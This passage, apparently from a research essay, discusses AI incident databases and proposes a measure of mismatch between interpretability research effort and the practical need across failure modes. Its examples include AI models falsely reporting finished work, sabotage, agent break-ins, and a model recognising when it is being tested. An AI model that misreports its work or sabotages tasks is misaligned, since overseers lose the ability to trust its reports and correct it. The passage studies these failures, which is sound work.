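Incident databases are an obvious source for measuring practical difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures from two of them. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone.

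These databases contain many of the everyday failures that critics want researchers to study. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed documented failures of language-model products and found that about a third were misinformation or fabrication. But reputational damage accounted for 87 per cent of the harms to organisations, which is unsurprising because the collection consists of cases that became public.

Most ordinary failures, such as a developer losing ten minutes to a false report, are too minor to reach the news. Tang and colleagues' study of programming sessions alone found about 45 times as many cases as the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide in 2025.

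*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, points out that databases built on media reports also over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet. That could mean OpenAI's products fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists follow the company more closely. The databases don't record how many times people used each product, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

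*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the recorded number of incidents is a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many go unreported. However, comparing these lower bounds can give badly wrong proportions. If journalists reported half of all serious break-ins by AI agents but only one in 100,000 invented citations, a database with ten reports of each would make them look equally common, when there had been 20 break-ins and a million invented citations.

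It is also hard to classify incidents by cause. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned a main failure mode to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement between raters on a sample of 150 was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, that is barely enough for a tentative conclusion. The researchers found that harm occurred more often with misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than with a defect in the model. Interpretability research could do little about many cases of the first three kinds, however well it explained the model.

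### A measure of mismatch

Someone with better data could compare effort with practical difficulty in three steps. The first is to estimate the need for each failure mode:

*need = frequency × severity × share left after ordinary fixes*

Ordinary fixes include better prompts, web search, further training and programs that check results. Including them keeps a failure from looking important to interpretability researchers if developers can already prevent it cheaply. The second step is to turn the needs into percentages of their total, and to do the same for research effort. The third is to calculate the mismatch:

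*mismatch = ½ × the sum of the differences between each need share and effort share, ignoring minus signs*

The result is 0 if the shares are identical, and 1 if all the effort goes to failures with no need. It is also the fraction of effort that would have to move to other failures for the shares to match. The table applies the measure to hypothetical figures, counting the harm done by one invented fact as 1.

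| Failure mode | Per 1,000 tasks | Severity | Share left | Need | Share of need | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| False reports of finished work | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 12 | 40% | 10% |
| Sabotage | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 8 | 27% | 70% |

The differences are about 13, 30 and 43 percentage points. Half their sum is 43, so the mismatch is about 0.43. A critic could say that this field puts far too much effort into studying sabotage and far too little into studying false reports.

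But if sabotage is ten times as severe as in the table, its need rises from 8 to 80, or 78 per cent of the total, and the mismatch falls to about 0.10. The field then looks well balanced and, if anything, spends slightly too little effort on sabotage. If sabotage is 100 times as severe, it accounts for 97 per cent of the need, and the mismatch rises to 0.27, this time because researchers give sabotage too little attention.

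The result therefore depends mostly on the severity estimate. The other figures are easier to measure or have less room to vary. For example, if better search reduced the share of invented facts left after ordinary fixes from 0.5 to 0.2, the mismatch would change only from 0.43 to 0.40. Estimates of how much damage sabotage might do can differ by a factor of 100 or more, for the same reasons that the break-even sum for rare failures is uncertain. Anyone who publishes a mismatch figure should give results for several severities. Two people who disagree about the field could then see whether they disagree about what researchers are doing or about how bad a disaster would be.

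### Categories and shared work

The choice of categories matters almost as much. If we combine false reports and sabotage under "dishonesty", the merged category has 67 per cent of the need and 80 per cent of the effort. The mismatch in the original example falls from 0.43 to 0.13, although no researcher has changed projects. Merging categories can lower the measured mismatch but never raise it, so critics of the field have a reason to divide failures finely and its defenders have a reason to group them. Both sides should agree on the categories before they start counting.

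Much interpretability research also applies to several failures at once. A better way to train probes might help detect invented facts, false reports and sabotage. Suppose 40 of the 70 percentage points of effort on sabotage go into general tools that researchers justify by mentioning sabotage. Dividing those 40 points equally among the three failures gives effort shares of 33, 23 and 43 per cent, and reduces the mismatch from 0.43 to 0.17.

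An equal division may give a tool too much credit, because a tool that could help with invented facts may never have done so. One solution is to count a tool towards a failure only after someone has shown that it helps with that failure, a standard similar to validation in Orgad and colleagues' account of actionability. The rest of the work could go in a separate category for basic research. The size of that category matters because a field that spends 60 per cent of its effort on tools with no demonstrated use has a different problem from one that spends 60 per cent on sabotage.

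### Where the next researcher should go

A mismatch of zero isn't necessarily the best result. A common and harmful failure may be so hard to understand that another 50 researchers would achieve nothing, while one good project might solve a smaller problem. Someone choosing a project should therefore ask how much their own work would reduce the need.

Matching each failure's share of effort to its share of need is ideal only in special cases. In one such case, each doubling of effort on a failure removes the same fraction of the need, whichever failure it is. The benefit of adding one researcher is then roughly proportional to need divided by current effort. Dividing the shares in the table gives about 1.7 for invented facts, 4.0 for false reports and 0.4 for sabotage, so the next researcher would do about ten times as much good by studying false reports as by studying sabotage.

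That advice changes if some problems are more tractable than others. If doubling the effort would remove 1 per cent of the need from false reports but 12 per cent of the need from sabotage, the next researcher should study sabotage, even though it already receives 70 per cent of the effort. The figures for tractability would come partly from past results. The auditors who suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests learned something that ordinary tests had missed, which is a reason to expect more from similar work. In the study of web agents, a few lines of code could catch every invented button, so even a full explanation of that failure might prevent very little.

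Looking inside a model doesn't always help with the failures that remain after ordinary fixes. Jiao and colleagues describe an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police arrived and handcuffed the student. Researchers could study why the model made the mistake, but some mistakes are inevitable. The school didn't require a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response, and doing so would have prevented the harm whatever caused the error.

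In other cases, the research already exists but developers haven't applied it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) studied failures in software built on AI models and concluded that existing research could have prevented some of them. If we measure need by the failures that remain in real products, these failures count toward it, even though the remedy is to get developers to use existing research. The share of failures left after ordinary fixes should therefore be measured in tests where someone has applied those fixes well.

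Studying a model's internals helps most clearly when people can act on what they learn. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting a set of medical concepts and then basing its assessment on them. When experts corrected the predicted concepts, the assessments improved significantly. But experts had to choose and label the concepts, and such concepts often don't carry over to another task. An estimate of what more research would achieve has to include the work of choosing and labeling concepts for each new use.

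### Drawing failures at random

All these calculations measure what researchers work on, and they depend on disputed estimates. Measuring how many real failures interpretability can explain would be more direct. Published examples can't provide that number, because researchers usually choose them after finding that a method works. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter, but only for prompts they had chosen themselves.

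A fairer test would draw failures at random from the records of a product in use:

1. Before seeing any cases, researchers define the failure, set a time limit for each case and decide what counts as an explanation. They could require a structure with a clear causal contribution to the failure, and a correct prediction about a new example.
2. They draw tasks at random and check the results, using a program where possible. Drawing from complaints would miss every false report that a user believed.
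3. They apply the method to every failure in the sample, including long and messy ones.
4. They report how many failures the method explained, how many it did not, and how many explanations led to a repair that worked.

In the invented example, about 25 of every 1,000 tasks fail, so researchers would have to check about 8,000 tasks to find 200 failures. If they explained 50 of the 200, the success rate would be 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 19 to 31 per cent. If they explained 5 of 20, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be about 9 to 49 per cent. At three hours per failure, the larger study would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. AI agents could do some of that work.

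A sample of 200 failures would very likely contain no sabotage, which accounts for only 1 in 2,500 of the failures in the example, so researchers would need a separate sample for each failure mode. For the rarest, they might have to use every known incident and say that the cases are not a random sample. They could then weight the result for each failure mode by its share of the need. If a method explained 40 per cent of invented facts, 10 per cent of false reports and 5 per cent of sabotage, it would explain 34 per cent of all failures, but its weighted score would be only 19 per cent. The first figure is higher because invented facts are so common.

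The test also needs a baseline. A second group could try to explain the same failures from the transcripts alone, with the same time limit, and test its explanations by changing the prompt or rerunning the task. Suppose the first group explains 50 of the 200 failures and the second explains 40, with 35 in both sets. Access to the model's internals then helped the first group explain 15 failures that the second group could not. If the second group had also explained all 50, that access would have added nothing for these failures.

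Access is the main obstacle, because companies hold both the records and the weights of the most widely used models. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of records, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators demand what they need. The records would have privacy protections, and companies that shared them in good faith would have some protection from lawsuits. But records would be enough only for the second group. The first group would also need to run the model and read its activations, which a company might have to do itself under an outsider's supervision.

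Researchers can try the method without such a system. They could give an open model several thousand ordinary programming tasks, save its activations and use a program to check whether it finished each task. The tasks would be less varied than those of a commercial product, but the researchers could publish every failure so that others could try to explain the ones they missed.
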